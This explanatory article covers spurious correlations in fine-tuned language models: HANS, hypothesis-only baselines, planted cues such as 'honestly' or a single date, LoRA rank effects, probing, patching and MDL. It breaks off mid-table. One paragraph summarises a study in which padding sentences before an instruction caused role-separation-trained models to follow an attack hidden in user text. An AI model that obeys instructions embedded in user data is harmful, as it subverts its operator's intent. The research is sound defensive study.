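# Spurious correlations learned during fine-tuning of language models, and which layers carry them

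## What a spurious correlation is, and what it means for a layer to carry one

A spurious correlation is a statistical link between a feature of the input and the label that holds in the training data but is not part of the task. A language model trained on such data can reach high accuracy by relying on this link, then fail on text where it doesn't hold. Researchers study when and why fine-tuning produces models that depend on spurious correlations, and where in the network that dependence is located. The question of location is hard to state precisely because people mean at least four different things when they say that a layer "carries" a spurious correlation.

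### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the parts of the network

Pretraining teaches a model to predict words in unlabelled text. BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), a Google model that interpretability researchers still study heavily, was trained to recover the 15% of tokens (words or pieces of words) hidden from it and to judge whether one passage followed another. GPT models instead predict each token from the ones before it. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and continues training on labelled examples of one task.

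In BERT's recipe, fine-tuning can change every weight, but it mostly adjusts weights learned in pretraining. The only new weights are in the classification head, a matrix that turns the model's final vector into one score per label. With three labels and the 768-dimensional vectors of BERT-base, the head adds 2,304 weights to about 110 million pretrained ones.

The network itself is a transformer, a stack of layers with the same design: 12 in BERT-base, 24 in BERT-large. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, and each layer then adds to that vector twice. Its attention heads take in the vectors at other token positions, weight them, and add a mixture of them to the current position. Its MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) then processes each position on its own and adds the result. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on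 the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, and leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation, layer $l$ computes

$$x^{\text{mid},l} = x^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(X^{l-1}), \qquad x^{l} = x^{\text{mid},l} + \text{MLP}^l(x^{\text{mid},l}),$$

where $X^{l-1}$ stands for the vectors at all the positions the heads can take in. The running vector $x$ is the residual stream. Because layers only add to it, whatever an early layer contributes stays there until a later layer cancels it. The final vector is then a sum of the embedding and the contributions of every head and MLP, which is why researchers can ask about each contribution separately. Attention is also the only route between positions, so any comparison of two sentences has to pass through some head.

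A classifier needs one vector for the whole input. BERT places a special CLS token (for "classification") before the text and passes that token's final vector to the classification head. In a GPT-style model, each position takes in only earlier ones, so the last token is the natural choice. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used GPT-2 as a classifier this way, without adding a head. They compared the scores the model gave to the tokens "A" and "B", which the prompt had defined as the two labels.

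### One sentence pair and the vocabulary

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. In an example from *Supervised and Unsupervised Probing of Shortcut Learning* (Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux, 2025), the premise "The pupil was asked by the teacher" entails "The teacher asked" but not "The pupil asked the teacher", though it contains every word of both. A rule that predicts entailment whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis is therefore right about the first and wrong about the second. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) called this rule the lexical overlap heuristic and introduced HANS, a test set in which half the pairs are counterexamples to it or to one of two narrower rules of the same kind.

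NLI training sets such as MNLI have three labels: entailment, neutral and contradiction. HANS merges the last two into "non-entailment" because a pair that is clearly not an entailment can still be hard to classify as neutral or contradiction. In the pupil example, the pair is neutral if the pupil may also have asked the teacher something, but a contradiction if the reader takes the premise as a full account of who asked whom.

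The *core feature* is the property that determines the label under the task's definition. In this pair, it is who asked whom. The *spurious correlation* is the link between high word overlap and the label "entailment" in the training data. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that relies on that link, and a *counterexample* is a pair on which the shortcut gives the wrong label.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) formally distinguishes spurious correlations in data from the shortcuts a model learns. A task maps input features to a target, and some subset of those features is relevant to solving it as intended. Any correlation between the target and a feature outside that subset is spurious, but it becomes a shortcut only when a model bases its decisions on it. A dataset can therefore contain many spurious correlations that a given model ignores. The definition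 doesn't depend on the strength of the correlation, so a feature outside the subset would be spurious even if it predicted the training label perfectly. If the relevant features also predicted the label perfectly, no training example could distinguish a rule based on them from one based on the spurious feature.

Someone has to decide which features count as relevant to a task. In statistics a spurious correlation is a non-causal one, but Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found that only 12 of 287 machine-learning papers used a causal definition. Far more used other criteria: whether the correlation generalises to new data (126 papers), is relevant to the task (104), does harm (80) or is one a human would use (53). A core feature is both relevant and generalisable, because it determines the label by definition and so keeps predicting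 it when the data change. For entailment, the task definition settles which features are core in most cases.

Spurious correlations also come from different sources. Some exist in the world, and others arise from how people collected the data. In MNLI, for example, crowdsourcing produced a link between the label "contradiction" and the words *nobody*, *no*, *never* and *nothing*. Researchers plant a third kind on purpose. Eshuijs and colleagues inserted actors' names into film reviews so that one name went with positive reviews and another with negative ones, which let them control how often the cue appeared and how reliably it matched the label.

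Experiments are easier to control when the spurious feature is an actor's name than when it is word overlap, because one can swap the name and leave the rest of the review alone. Work on images often assumes a clean split of this kind. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025), for instance, writes the input as $z = [x, y]$, with a core part $x$ (a boat in the foreground) and a spurious part $y$ (the blue background). Word overlap is a relation between two sentences, so changing it requires rewriting at least one of them, which may also change the meaning.

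### A thousand training pairs

Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on 1,000 sentence pairs with these counts:

| | Entailment | Non-entailment |
|---|---|---|
| High overlap | 450 | 50 |
| Low overlap | 50 | 450 |

The pure overlap rule predicts entailment for the top row and non-entailment for the bottom row. It is right on 900 of the 1,000 training pairs, or 90%. On a balanced set with 250 pairs in each cell, it scores 50%, the same as chance. On the 100 counterexamples (high-overlap non-entailments and low-overlap entailments), it scores 0%. A model that used the core feature would score 100% on all three sets, so its advantage over the shortcut on the training data is only ten points.

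The split in the top row is close to the one in MNLI. McCoy and colleagues counted the MNLI training pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, and found 2,158 that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it, about 89% to 11%. The table exaggerates how common such pairs are, since they make up half of the toy data but well under 1% of MNLI's roughly 392,000 training pairs. HANS tests only the top row, because all its pairs have high overlap.

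*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) popularised this way of dividing a dataset, with one group for each combination of cue and label. Its version of MNLI combines the presence or absence of a negation word with the three labels, giving six groups. The smallest group, entailments with a negation word, has only 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples, so what happens in it barely affects an average over the whole set.

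The *robustness gap* makes it visible:

$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy where the shortcut holds} - \text{accuracy on a stated comparison set},$$

where the comparison set is one on which the shortcut fails or carries no information. For the pure overlap rule the gap is 100 points against the counterexamples (100 − 0) and 50 points against the balanced set (100 − 50). Nothing about the model differs between those two figures. If accuracy is $a$ where the shortcut holds and $c$ on the counterexamples, a set made up half of each gives a gap of $a - (a+c)/2 = (a-c)/2$, always half the size. A gap without its comparison set is close to meaningless.

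Most trained models will fall somewhere between the two pure rules. A model might get 98% of the 900 supporting pairs right and 60% of the 100 counterexamples. Its average on the training mix is 94.2%, which looks good, but its accuracy is 38 points lower on the counterexamples than on the supporting pairs. The 60% could also be uneven, with the model getting all 50 low-overlap entailments right but only 10 of the 50 high-overlap non-entailments. Such a model has learned half the shortcut, because it treats high overlap as a sign of entailment but does not treat low overlap as a sign of non-entailment.

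Sagawa and colleagues would report this model's *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the lowest-scoring group, as 20%. Paranjape, Dasigi and colleagues (2022), in *AGRO*, instead use "worst group" for any group in which the correlation fails, so by their definition the table has two worst groups.

A gap is also weaker evidence than it seems, because counterexamples may be hard for other reasons. The pupil's premise is in the passive voice, and a model that misreads passives will get it wrong even without an overlap rule. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a control that takes examples where the cue is present but the true label contradicts it, measures how often the model predicts the label that usually goes with the cue, and compares that rate with the rate when the cue is absent. In the table, this means comparing the 50 high-overlap non-entailments with the 450 low-overlap ones. If the model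 labels 30% of each set "entailment", overlap is not the cause. The comparison depends on the two sets being otherwise similar, so they would need similar proportions of passives.

### Four meanings of "this layer carries the shortcut"

Someone who claims that layer 10 of 12 carries the shortcut may mean that *the cue is decodable there*. Researchers usually test this with a linear probe, a linear classifier $\hat{y} = g(W h_l + b)$ trained on the frozen representations $h_l$ of layer $l$ to predict a property such as whether overlap is high. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the name and stressed that the probe does not affect the model's training. High accuracy on new inputs shows that the property is decodable.

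Low probe accuracy is weaker evidence than high accuracy, because a non-linear probe may recover structure that a linear one misses (*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, 2026). Neither high nor low accuracy can establish whether the model depends on the information (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Extractability, which measures in bits how easily a probe learns the property, matters more than accuracy for explaining why a model picks one feature over another.

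The claim may instead be that *the model's output depends on the cue at that layer*. Testing this requires an intervention. The most common is patching, which means running the model on one input, replacing a single component's activation with its value on another input, and measuring how much the output changes. Ferrando and colleagues write the patched run as $f(x \mid \text{do}(f^c(x) = \tilde{h}))$, where $f^c(x)$ is the activation of component $c$ and $\tilde{h}$ is its replacement. The two inputs should differ in the cue and as little else as possible. Eshuijs and colleagues, for example, replaced the planted actor's name with a neutral one of the same gender and number of tokens. Such a pair is much harder to write when the cue is overlap.

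The claim that a layer carries a spurious correlation may instead mean that *fine-tuning changed the layer's weights*. The evidence is the weight update, $\Delta W = W_{\text{fine-tuned}} - W_{\text{pretrained}}$, which anyone with both sets of weights can compute without running the model. The size of the update shows how much the weights changed, but not whether the change encodes the shortcut, because the model also learns other things during fine-tuning.

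Finally, someone looking for a remedy may say that a layer carries the correlation if *changing or retraining that layer removes the reliance*. They might retrain one layer on balanced data, or switch off one head, and check that the gap closes while accuracy stays high where the shortcut holds. They need to check accuracy too because a ruined model also has no gap. They can't learn where or how to make the change just by finding the cue with a probe. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of failures in medical question answering, cautions more generally that decodability does not identify a target for intervention.

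The answers can be far apart, as an invented 12-layer model shows. In layer 3, an attention head left over from pretraining compares the two sentences and adds an overlap signal to the CLS vector. Layer 6, also unchanged since pretraining, adds a signal for whether the same person asks in both sentences. Fine-tuning on the thousand pairs then changes the MLP in layer 10 so that the overlap signal makes the model more likely to predict "entailment". No layer cancels the overlap signal, and nothing uses the signal from layer 6. Fine-tuning also changes layer 12 heavily, removing word-prediction information that the new task does not need.

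| What "carries" means | Layers in the invented model |
|---|---|
| The cue is decodable from the CLS vector | 3 to 12 |
| Patching a component's contribution changes the reliance on overlap | 3 and 10 |
| Fine-tuning changed the weights | 10 and, most of all, 12 |
| Retraining that layer alone could remove the reliance | any from 6 to 12 |

The last row may look odd because layer 11 had no part in the fault, yet retraining it on balanced data could repair the model. The overlap signal and the signal for who asked whom both reach layer 11, so it could learn to cancel the push from layer 10 and add a better one based on the second signal. Retraining layer 4 could only erase the overlap signal, because the signal that should replace it does not exist until layer 6, so accuracy would collapse as the gap closed. Layer 3, where the cue enters, has not changed since pretraining, so comparing weights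 before and after fine-tuning would not reveal its role.

Published measures do not always keep these meanings apart. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux train probes to predict the correct label of MNLI and HANS pairs from a layer's representations, and use the difference in probe accuracy to measure how much the model relies on overlap. The probes measure how well the label, rather than the cue, can be decoded, but the results are used to support a claim about dependence. This measure would fail on the invented model, because a probe at layer 12 could pick up the unused signal about who asked whom and do equally well on both kinds of pair, even though the model's answers always followed overlap. A measure of this kind needs to be checked against the model's outputs, as Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux also do.

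## Behavioural tests of what fine-tuned models rely on

A behavioural test changes a model's input and records the effect on its output. It needs no access to weights or activations, so it can show that a model relies on a cue but not where in the network this happens. Some of the earliest tests in NLI left out half of the input.

### Classifiers without the premise

Whether a premise entails a hypothesis depends on both sentences, so a classifier that receives only the hypothesis should do no better than always giving the most common label, which is right about 35% of the time on MNLI. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on hypotheses alone, and it labelled about 67% of SNLI (an older NLI dataset) and 53% of MNLI correctly. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses had revealed the labels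 through vague wording as well as negation. The hypothesis-only model in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak and colleagues, 2018) beat the majority label on six of ten NLI datasets, according to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019).

These scores describe datasets, and a model that receives both sentences may still ignore the cue. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) tried to test the models themselves by training them on full pairs and removing the premise only at test time. BERT then scored 35.5% and RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with more pretraining, scored 35.2%, against 35.4% for the majority label. Two older recurrent networks scored 37.4% and 45.2%. The paper interprets the transformers' scores as unbiased guessing, which seems too generous. A hypothesis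 without a premise is unlike anything in the training data, and a model that gave every such input the same label would also score about 35%, however it treats the word *never* when a premise is present.

A full model can also score about the same as a hypothesis-only one because the premises are too hard for it to use. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced ANLI, a dataset that people wrote over three rounds to fool the models of the time. On the second round, RoBERTa trained on ANLI scored 43.3% with both sentences and 42.6% with the hypothesis alone. The same comparison on MNLI gave 86.3% and 51.9%, so the model had probably not learned to ignore premises, and the second-round premises were more likely too hard for it.

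### HANS

HANS takes a more direct route, with pairs aimed at the lexical overlap rule and two narrower ones. Each narrower rule is a special case of the one above it:

| Rule | The premise entails any hypothesis that... | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | uses only words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor |
| Subsequence | is an unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced |
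| Constituent | is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept |

For each rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates that support it and five that contradict it, then generated 1,000 pairs from each template, for a total of 30,000. They kept the subsets separate, so no lexical overlap pair also falls under one of the narrower rules. They also chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, because a model could otherwise reject "the book read the student" without comparing it with the premise.

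BERT-base, fine-tuned on MNLI, scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. On HANS it was almost always right when the answer was "entailment" and far below chance (50%) when it was not. Three older models showed the same pattern, scoring below 10% on most of the non-entailment subsets. BERT's accuracy varied more across these subsets. Among the lexical overlap pairs, it got 39% right when the premise had a joint subject ("The actor and the doctor saw the artist" does not entail "The actor saw the doctor") but 0% when the hypothesis swapped subject and object. Among the constituent pairs, it got 49% right when the hypothesis repeated the clause after *if*, and 0% when it repeated the main clause. The pure overlap rule would score 0% on all of these, so BERT was using something besides overlap on some of them, which an average over HANS hides.

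Difficulty alone doesn't explain why the models' errors on HANS fell almost entirely on non-entailments. When McCoy and colleagues gave part of HANS to people, linguists scored 97% and crowd workers scored 76%. Similar crowd workers had reached 92% on MNLI, so HANS is a harder test, but the crowd workers were about equally accurate on its entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%).

The training data contained few examples that could have taught BERT not to rely on the overlap rule. Of the 261 MNLI pairs that contradict the rule, 133 have a negation in the premise that is missing from the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle those with another shortcut, predicting contradiction whenever a negation disappears. That leaves 128 pairs out of 392,702 as evidence against the overlap rule.

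When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI, BERT scored very well on HANS and no worse on MNLI (84.4%, against 84.1% before). They then withheld some sentence types from the added data to see whether BERT had learned more than the templates. It handled new sentences that opened with an adverb such as *certainly* or *probably*, but scored 0% on passive premises that entail the hypothesis, apparently because the added data contained only passives that do not. If so, BERT had replaced the overlap rule with a rule that a passive premise means "non-entailment". Counterexamples can therefore remove one shortcut and teach another, and a test of only the original shortcut would not detect the new one.

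### A few counterexamples, and a hundred runs

BERT still did better on HANS than most models without pretraining. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, traced this kind of advantage to the few counterexamples in the training data, from which pretrained models generalised better than models trained from scratch. When such examples became scarce, pretrained models did as badly as the others. On this account, pretraining helps a model learn from exceptions to the word-overlap pattern but doesn't by itself stop the model from relying on overlap.

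Chance plays a large part in the result, as expected if a few hundred pairs decide it. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs used the same pretrained weights and data, and differed only in the random starting weights of the classification head and the order of the training examples. Accuracy on the MNLI development set stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, but accuracy on HANS pairs that swap subject and object ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

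"BERT fine-tuned on MNLI" describes both the run at 0% and the run at 66.2%, so it is too broad a label for a claim about which layer carries the overlap shortcut. Patching or probing a single fine-tuned model gives evidence only about that model, and its MNLI accuracy doesn't show which kind of run it was. A claim about layers in general needs several runs, each with its own HANS score, and at least a check that the shortcut appears in the same layers in runs with similar scores. The spread also limits comparisons between training methods, since a difference of ten or twenty points between two single runs could be due to chance.

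### Planted shortcuts in newer models

BERT-base is small and old, and many tests of newer models plant a cue in the data instead of looking for an existing one. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, planted seven kinds. Three depend on which words occur: the word "honestly", any of 15 phrases with a similar meaning, or the name of a country as opposed to a city. Two depend on style, and for these they rewrote reviews in either formal or casual language, or in imitation of either Shakespeare or Hemingway. The last two depend on topic. In reviews of how a beer feels in the mouth, the cue is whether the text also discusses the beer's aroma, or whether it praises the aroma.

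Zhou and colleagues inserted the word "honestly" into Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, with a probability that rose by 25 percentage points per star, from 0% for one-star reviews to 100% for five-star reviews. The ordinary test set kept this pattern, and the anti-test set reversed it. BERT relied on every kind of cue they tested. Its accuracy fell most on a dataset of emotions, where "honestly" was associated with excitement and its absence with neutral text, dropping from 91.4% on the ordinary test set to 20.3% on the anti-test set.

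They then fine-tuned Llama2-7b, Llama2-13b and Llama3-8b on the same data and compared each with BERT on 12 combinations of dataset and cue. The Llama model lost less macro F1 (an accuracy-like score that gives every label equal weight) in 33 of the 36 comparisons. Larger Llama models did not consistently lose less than smaller ones. When formal language was the cue in Yelp reviews, Llama3-8b lost 0.251 and Llama2-7b lost 0.030. The largest loss of all, 0.562 for Llama2-13b on "honestly", is weak evidence because it is not marked as statistically significant.

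A model whose score drops less can still perform worse. With the 15 similar phrases as the cue on Yelp, Llama2-13b fell from 0.439 to 0.297 and BERT from 0.634 to 0.431, so Llama2-13b had the smaller drop but scored lower on both test sets. In other tests, a Llama model does score higher on the reversed set. With "honestly" as the cue on Yelp, Llama2-7b scored 0.472 on that set and BERT scored 0.314.

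Zhou and colleagues also weakened the cue by multiplying every insertion probability by 0.8. They measured the word's influence with SHAP, a method that divides a model's output among the words of the input. In BERT, the influence of "honestly" towards a five-star prediction fell from 1.58 to 0.53. Yet a review containing "honestly" was just as likely to be a five-star review as before, because every probability shrank by the same factor. The word occurred less often, and its absence was less informative about the rating. A model's reliance on a cue therefore depends on more than how well the cue's presence predicts the label.

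How small can the cue be? Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, inserted a single date into each training text of one class and none into the other. They fine-tuned with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap method that freezes the pretrained weights and learns only a restricted weight update,

$$\Delta W = BA,$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. The number $r$ is the rank. For a 768 × 768 weight matrix, an update of rank 1 has 1,536 trainable numbers instead of 589,824. At test time, Mateos Salles and colleagues put a date into all 25,000 texts. A model that had learned to associate dates with class 0 assigned 24,686 of them to class 0. A model trained with the opposite association assigned 24,488 to class 1. Without planted dates in training, the split was 14,003 to 10,997.

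That is close to complete control by one token, but the date predicted the class perfectly in training, so nothing in the data opposed the shortcut. Most of their other experiments put the cue into only half of the texts of one class, and there the headline measure needs care. Their "accuracy degradation" is accuracy on texts where the cue agrees with the label, minus accuracy on clean texts. It is a robustness gap against a set where the cue carries no information, and it has a low ceiling. Suppose a model gets a share $a$ of the clean texts in the affected class right. If half of those texts now carry the cue and the model always follows it, accuracy on the class rises to $(1+a)/2$, and the average over two classes rises by

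$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1+a}{2}-a\right)=\frac{1-a}{4}.$$

For $a = 0.96$ this is one percentage point. Llama-3-8B showed a difference of 0.95 points on film reviews. An accurate model that always followed the cue would show about the same difference, so this small value does not show that Llama-3-8B was barely affected by the cue. Mistral-Small-24B, the largest model they tested, showed a difference of 12.3 points. If its test set had the same proportions as the training set, as they describe, the model correctly classified at most about half of the clean reviews in the affected class. It may have learned that a review without a date probably belongs to the other class, as two thirds of such reviews did in training.

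Testing on counterexamples avoids the ceiling. Mateos Salles and colleagues did this with short film reviews. They planted words in the training reviews, such as "Einstein" in positive ones and "Tokyo" in negative ones, then had language models paraphrase the reviews to see whether this would remove the words. They fine-tuned models on the paraphrases and inserted the opposite label's word into clean test reviews. In the eight setups where over 75% of the planted words had survived paraphrasing, the inserted word overrode the model's prediction 62% to 85% of the time.

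In the same experiments, models fine-tuned at higher LoRA ranks usually relied more on the planted token when each text contained only one. When planted tokens made up 10% of the text, higher ranks meant less reliance on them. *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts* (Mateos Salles, 2026) suggests that learning a shortcut requires changing the weights in only one direction, while learning the real task requires several, so extra rank helps the task only once the shortcut has stopped reducing the training error. The paper presents this as a consistent account, not a proof. Training time may explain much of the 10% result more simply. In the smallest model, the difference between rank 1 and rank 64 was 13.2 points after 500 training steps but only 0.9 after 30,000, so the rank-1 update may mostly have been slower to learn the task. The problem also occurred without LoRA. When Mateos Salles updated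 all the weights, five models showed differences of 1.5 to 14.8 points, and the two largest models did worst.

Fine-tuning can also produce shortcuts that nobody planted. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) examined language models trained to follow a system instruction and treat the user's text as data. The models appeared to tell the two apart until the researchers inserted harmless sentences before the key instruction. The scores then shifted sharply towards the output that an attack in the user's text was designed to produce. The models had partly learned to treat whatever is near the beginning of the text as the instruction. Adding training examples with uninformative tokens before the instruction weakened this shortcut, much as added counterexamples had done for word overlap.

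### Inherited from pretraining or learned in fine-tuning

A planted date has no connection with film ratings in the pretraining data, so a model can only have learned that link in fine-tuning. Social stereotypes are harder to trace to one stage because pretraining text is full of them too. *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) tested whether stereotypes in a pretrained model carry over to classifiers built from it, using two tasks: recognising toxic comments and predicting a person's occupation from a short biography. Reducing bias in the model before fine-tuning did little to change how the classifiers treated different groups. Bias in the fine-tuning data explained the differences better. Pretraining still mattered, because simply changing how often groups and labels occurred together in the fine-tuning data did not reduce these differences when the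 model was pretrained.

A spurious correlation learned in fine-tuning may involve a feature the model already learned in pretraining. In Zhou and colleagues' country-and-city test, BERT lost 0.334 in macro F1 on Yelp when the pattern reversed, even though none of the place names in the test set had appeared in the training set. It must have attached the rating to something like "name of a country", a category it could hardly have learned from restaurant reviews. Pretraining also supplies features that would support the right answer. McCoy and colleagues note that the same BERT model does well on subject–verb agreement, which requires it to find the subject of a sentence, yet scored 0% when subject and object changed places. They think it unlikely that fine-tuning had erased this ability. More likely, training on MNLI did too little to make the model apply it.

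Work on image models gives a mathematical reason to expect that pretraining alone won't stop a model from using a spurious correlation. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, start with logistic regression, a linear classifier with weights $w$. Suppose all training inputs lie in a subspace $W_{\text{ref}}$ of the input space, meaning that some directions never vary in the training data. Each step of gradient descent changes $w$ by a weighted sum of training inputs, so it can only move $w$ within $W_{\text{ref}}$. Inside that subspace the training loss has a single best solution $w^*_{\text{ref}}$, which training reaches from any starting point. Outside it, the initial weights never change. The result is

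$$\hat{w} = w^*_{\text{ref}} + \text{proj}_{W_{\text{ref}}^{\perp}}\, w_{\text{init}},$$

where the last term is the part of the initial weights at right angles to the training data. Pretraining enters only through $w_{\text{init}}$. It can therefore change predictions on inputs with something new in them, but not on inputs that merely recombine what was in the training data. A counterexample to a spurious correlation is usually of the latter kind: both the cue and the label are familiar, and only the pairing is rare.

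Cohen-Wang and colleagues then tested this on a much larger vision model. When they gave training images a colour tint that predicted the label and then broke the link at test time, pretrained models were hardly more robust than models trained from scratch that were equally accurate on images like those in training. Pretraining helped a great deal when the test images were upside down or had a tint that was absent from training. Better data did help against bias. In a task of classifying hair colour in photographs, fine-tuning on 64 balanced examples gave a more robust model than fine-tuning on a large biased dataset.

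This result may not carry over to language models unchanged. The theorem assumes that the training loss has a minimum, but logistic regression has none when some rule separates the classes perfectly, as a planted date does. It also treats the features as fixed, while fine-tuning a transformer changes them. And Tu and colleagues found that pretraining helps language models on counterexamples, as long as the training data contain a few. The two results may be compatible, since many constructions in HANS are rare in MNLI, and generalising to them from a few hundred MNLI exceptions partly requires handling new inputs. Both results indicate that pretraining does not make up for the lack of exceptions when the training data contain almost none, which is the case that matters most here.

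### Identical outputs, different layers

If fine-tuning adds a link between an old feature and a label, we can't tell from the model's outputs which layer it changed, even with unlimited test data. Take a simplified model in which layer 3 multiplies the amount of word overlap, $o$, by a weight $a$, and layer 10 multiplies the result by a weight $b$ and adds it to the score for "entailment". Overlap then contributes $abo$ to the score. In the pretrained model, $a = b = 1$. One fine-tuning run raises $a$ to 2 and another raises $b$ to 2. Both models add $2o$ to the score of every sentence pair, so they give the same answers on MNLI, HANS and any other test, and their robustness gaps are identical. But undoing the change means editing layer 3 in the first model and layer 10 in the second.

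## Why a model adopts one feature rather than another

BERT fails on HANS even though a probe can recover who did what to whom from its representations with over 90% accuracy, and MNLI contains at least some exceptions to the overlap rule. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) hypothesises that whether a model adopts a feature depends on how extractable the feature is after pretraining and how strongly the fine-tuning data favour it. On this hypothesis, a model can adopt an easily extracted shortcut over a core feature that predicts the label better, unless the data contain enough counterexamples.

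### One gradient step, and the steps after it

Logistic regression is the simplest model in which this happens. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the model predict the sign of the logit $z = w \cdot x$. With learning rate $\eta$, each step of gradient descent changes the weight on feature $i$ by

$$\Delta w_i = \eta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\,y\,x_i\,\sigma(-yz)\,\right],$$

where $\sigma(-yz)$ is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong label. If all weights start at zero, that probability is ½ for every example, so the first step is $\eta\,\mathbb{E}[y\,x_i]/2$.

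Suppose the shortcut feature takes the values $+3$ and $-3$ and its sign agrees with the label 90% of the time. The core feature takes the values $+1$ and $-1$ and always agrees. Size stands in for extractability here, since a feature that pretraining has made prominent moves the representation further. After one step the weights are

$$w_s = \eta\,\frac{3(0.9-0.1)}{2} = 1.2\eta, \qquad w_c = \eta\,\frac{1}{2} = 0.5\eta.$$

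Multiplying each weight by the size of its feature gives the contributions to the logit, $3.6\eta$ from the shortcut and $0.5\eta$ from the core feature. On most examples both push towards the right label. On a counterexample the shortcut pushes towards the wrong label and outweighs the core feature by $3.1\eta$, so the model misclassifies the example whatever the learning rate.

A feature's size affects its contribution twice, because it enlarges the gradient and then multiplies the resulting weight. A shortcut of size $k$ that agrees with the label at rate $p$ contributes $\eta k^2(2p-1)/2$ after one step. With $k = 3$, it would outweigh the core feature even if it agreed with the label only 56% of the time.

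As training continues, examples that the model already gets right have a small $\sigma(-yz)$ and contribute less to the gradient, while counterexamples contribute more. Every example still pushes the core weight up, but the shortcut weight rises only until the 10% of counterexamples push it down as hard as the other 90% push it up. With $\eta = 0.1$, the shortcut's contribution peaks at about 1.8 after 28 steps, when the core feature's is about 0.6. The model starts to get counterexamples right after roughly 100 steps, and until then its training accuracy stays at 90%. The shortcut's contribution eventually falls towards $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$, not zero, while the core feature's keeps growing.

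This correction takes time, and fine-tuning is usually short. It also requires counterexamples, training examples in which the shortcut disagrees with the label. Without them, each step would raise the two weights in a ratio of 3 to 1, the contributions would stay at 9 to 1, and the model would misclassify a counterexample no matter how long it trained.

Which feature a model adopts may also depend on whether the model is linear. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) generated artificial data in which they could vary a feature's predictivity separately from its availability, which was mostly the factor by which they scaled the feature up. They measured how much more a trained network relied on the shortcut than the statistically best classifier would. Linear networks showed little excess reliance, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was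 enough to produce it. Adding more layers increased the excess reliance in a test where the shortcut was 64 times larger than the core feature but was right 85% of the time, compared with 90% for the core feature.

Hermann and colleagues also derived this difference for very wide two-layer networks. A network with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product $a\mu$, where $a$ is the feature's scale and $\mu$ grows with its predictivity. If two features are equally predictive, the network is always more sensitive to the more available one. The proof uses several approximations, and the difference in sensitivity first appears in a ninth derivative, so the proof is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size. All of this work was on vectors and images. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), also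 on images, reports that a shortcut's measured availability rises with its correlation with the label, so availability and predictivity may be hard to separate in practice.

### Measuring extractability in bits

Testing the hypothesis on text requires a measure of extractability, because the "size" of a feature such as word overlap can't be read directly from BERT. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, count the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations. This minimum description length (MDL) is small if the probe learns the property quickly. Probe accuracy is a poorer measure because a flexible probe with enough data can learn almost anything.

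Suppose a sender and a receiver both hold $n$ representations, and only the sender knows the labels, each of which has $K$ possible values. Without any learning, the labels cost $n \log_2 K$ bits. This is the uniform code. Online coding reduces the cost as follows:

1. The sender transmits the first $t_1$ labels with the uniform code.
2. Sender and receiver each train the same probe on those $t_1$ examples, with the same random seed, so they end up with identical probes.
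3. The sender uses the probe to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so confident correct predictions are cheap and confident errors are expensive.
4. Both retrain the probe on everything sent so far, and repeat until no labels are left.

If the blocks end at $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, and $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples, the total is

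$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right).$$

Compression is the ratio of the two code lengths, $C = n \log_2 K / L_{\text{online}}$. A property that the probe can't learn has a $C$ of about 1 or less. Because $C$ is a ratio, it can be compared across datasets of different sizes. Researchers have used it to study debiased models.

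Take 1,000 yes-or-no labels, which cost 1,000 bits under the uniform code, and two invented features:

| Block | Probe trained on | Easy feature | Hard feature |
|---|---|---|---|
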